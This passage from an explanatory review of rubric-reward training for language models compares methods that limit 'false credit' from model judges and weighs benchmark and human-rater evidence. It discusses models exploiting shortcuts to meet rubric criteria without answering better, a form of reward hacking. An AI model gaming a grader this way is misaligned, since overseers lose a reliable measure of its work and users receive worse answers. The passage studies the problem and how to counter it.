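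Yang and colleagues limit false credit by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one shortcut. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training score on ResearchQA from 50.4 to 57.4, although scores still fell after their peak. But a real success on a rare criterion then counts only about half the time. In the same study, POW3R's reweighting led to a lower late-training score than ordinary training on difficult HealthBench prompts (27.0 against 28.2). Giving more weight to criteria on which verdicts vary may also amplify the judge's mistakes.

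MetaRubric has the judge give a response three marks for each criterion: whether it satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether it supports that content with evidence. The lowest mark determines the credit. With Qwen3-4B, removing these evidence checks lowered accuracy on difficult HealthBench prompts by 1.2 points. The full method also scored 78.4 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with known answers, compared with 72.4 for GRPO. But a different training algorithm with the ordinary judge reached 76.6, and each result comes from a single run.

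Tests with fixed answers, such as GPQA-Diamond for science and MedQA for medical exam questions, avoid the judge's errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports mixed results on these two tests.

| Test and model | Untrained | Rubric training | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B | 41.1 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
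| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 69.0 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

Rubric training improved the science scores, so not all of its benefits are artifacts of the judges' scoring. In medicine, the models met more HealthBench criteria without answering exam questions better. But multiple-choice tests can't measure whether a long answer is clear or useful, and these are the qualities most at risk.

### Little evidence from human readers

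The main results for RuscaRL, RISE-RL, HeRL and CriPO come from model judges and automatic tests. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the criteria, but a model applied them. That model agreed with physicians' verdicts slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1), and it did worst at judging whether a response was suitably detailed.

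The clearest evidence from human judges concerns ordinary rubric training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans written by a 30-billion-parameter model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70 per cent of their assessments and gave them an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. They also judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8 per cent of the rubric, up from 73.8. In this case the model met more criteria and also wrote better plans, but thoroughness helps a research plan more than it helps an answer to a worried parent.
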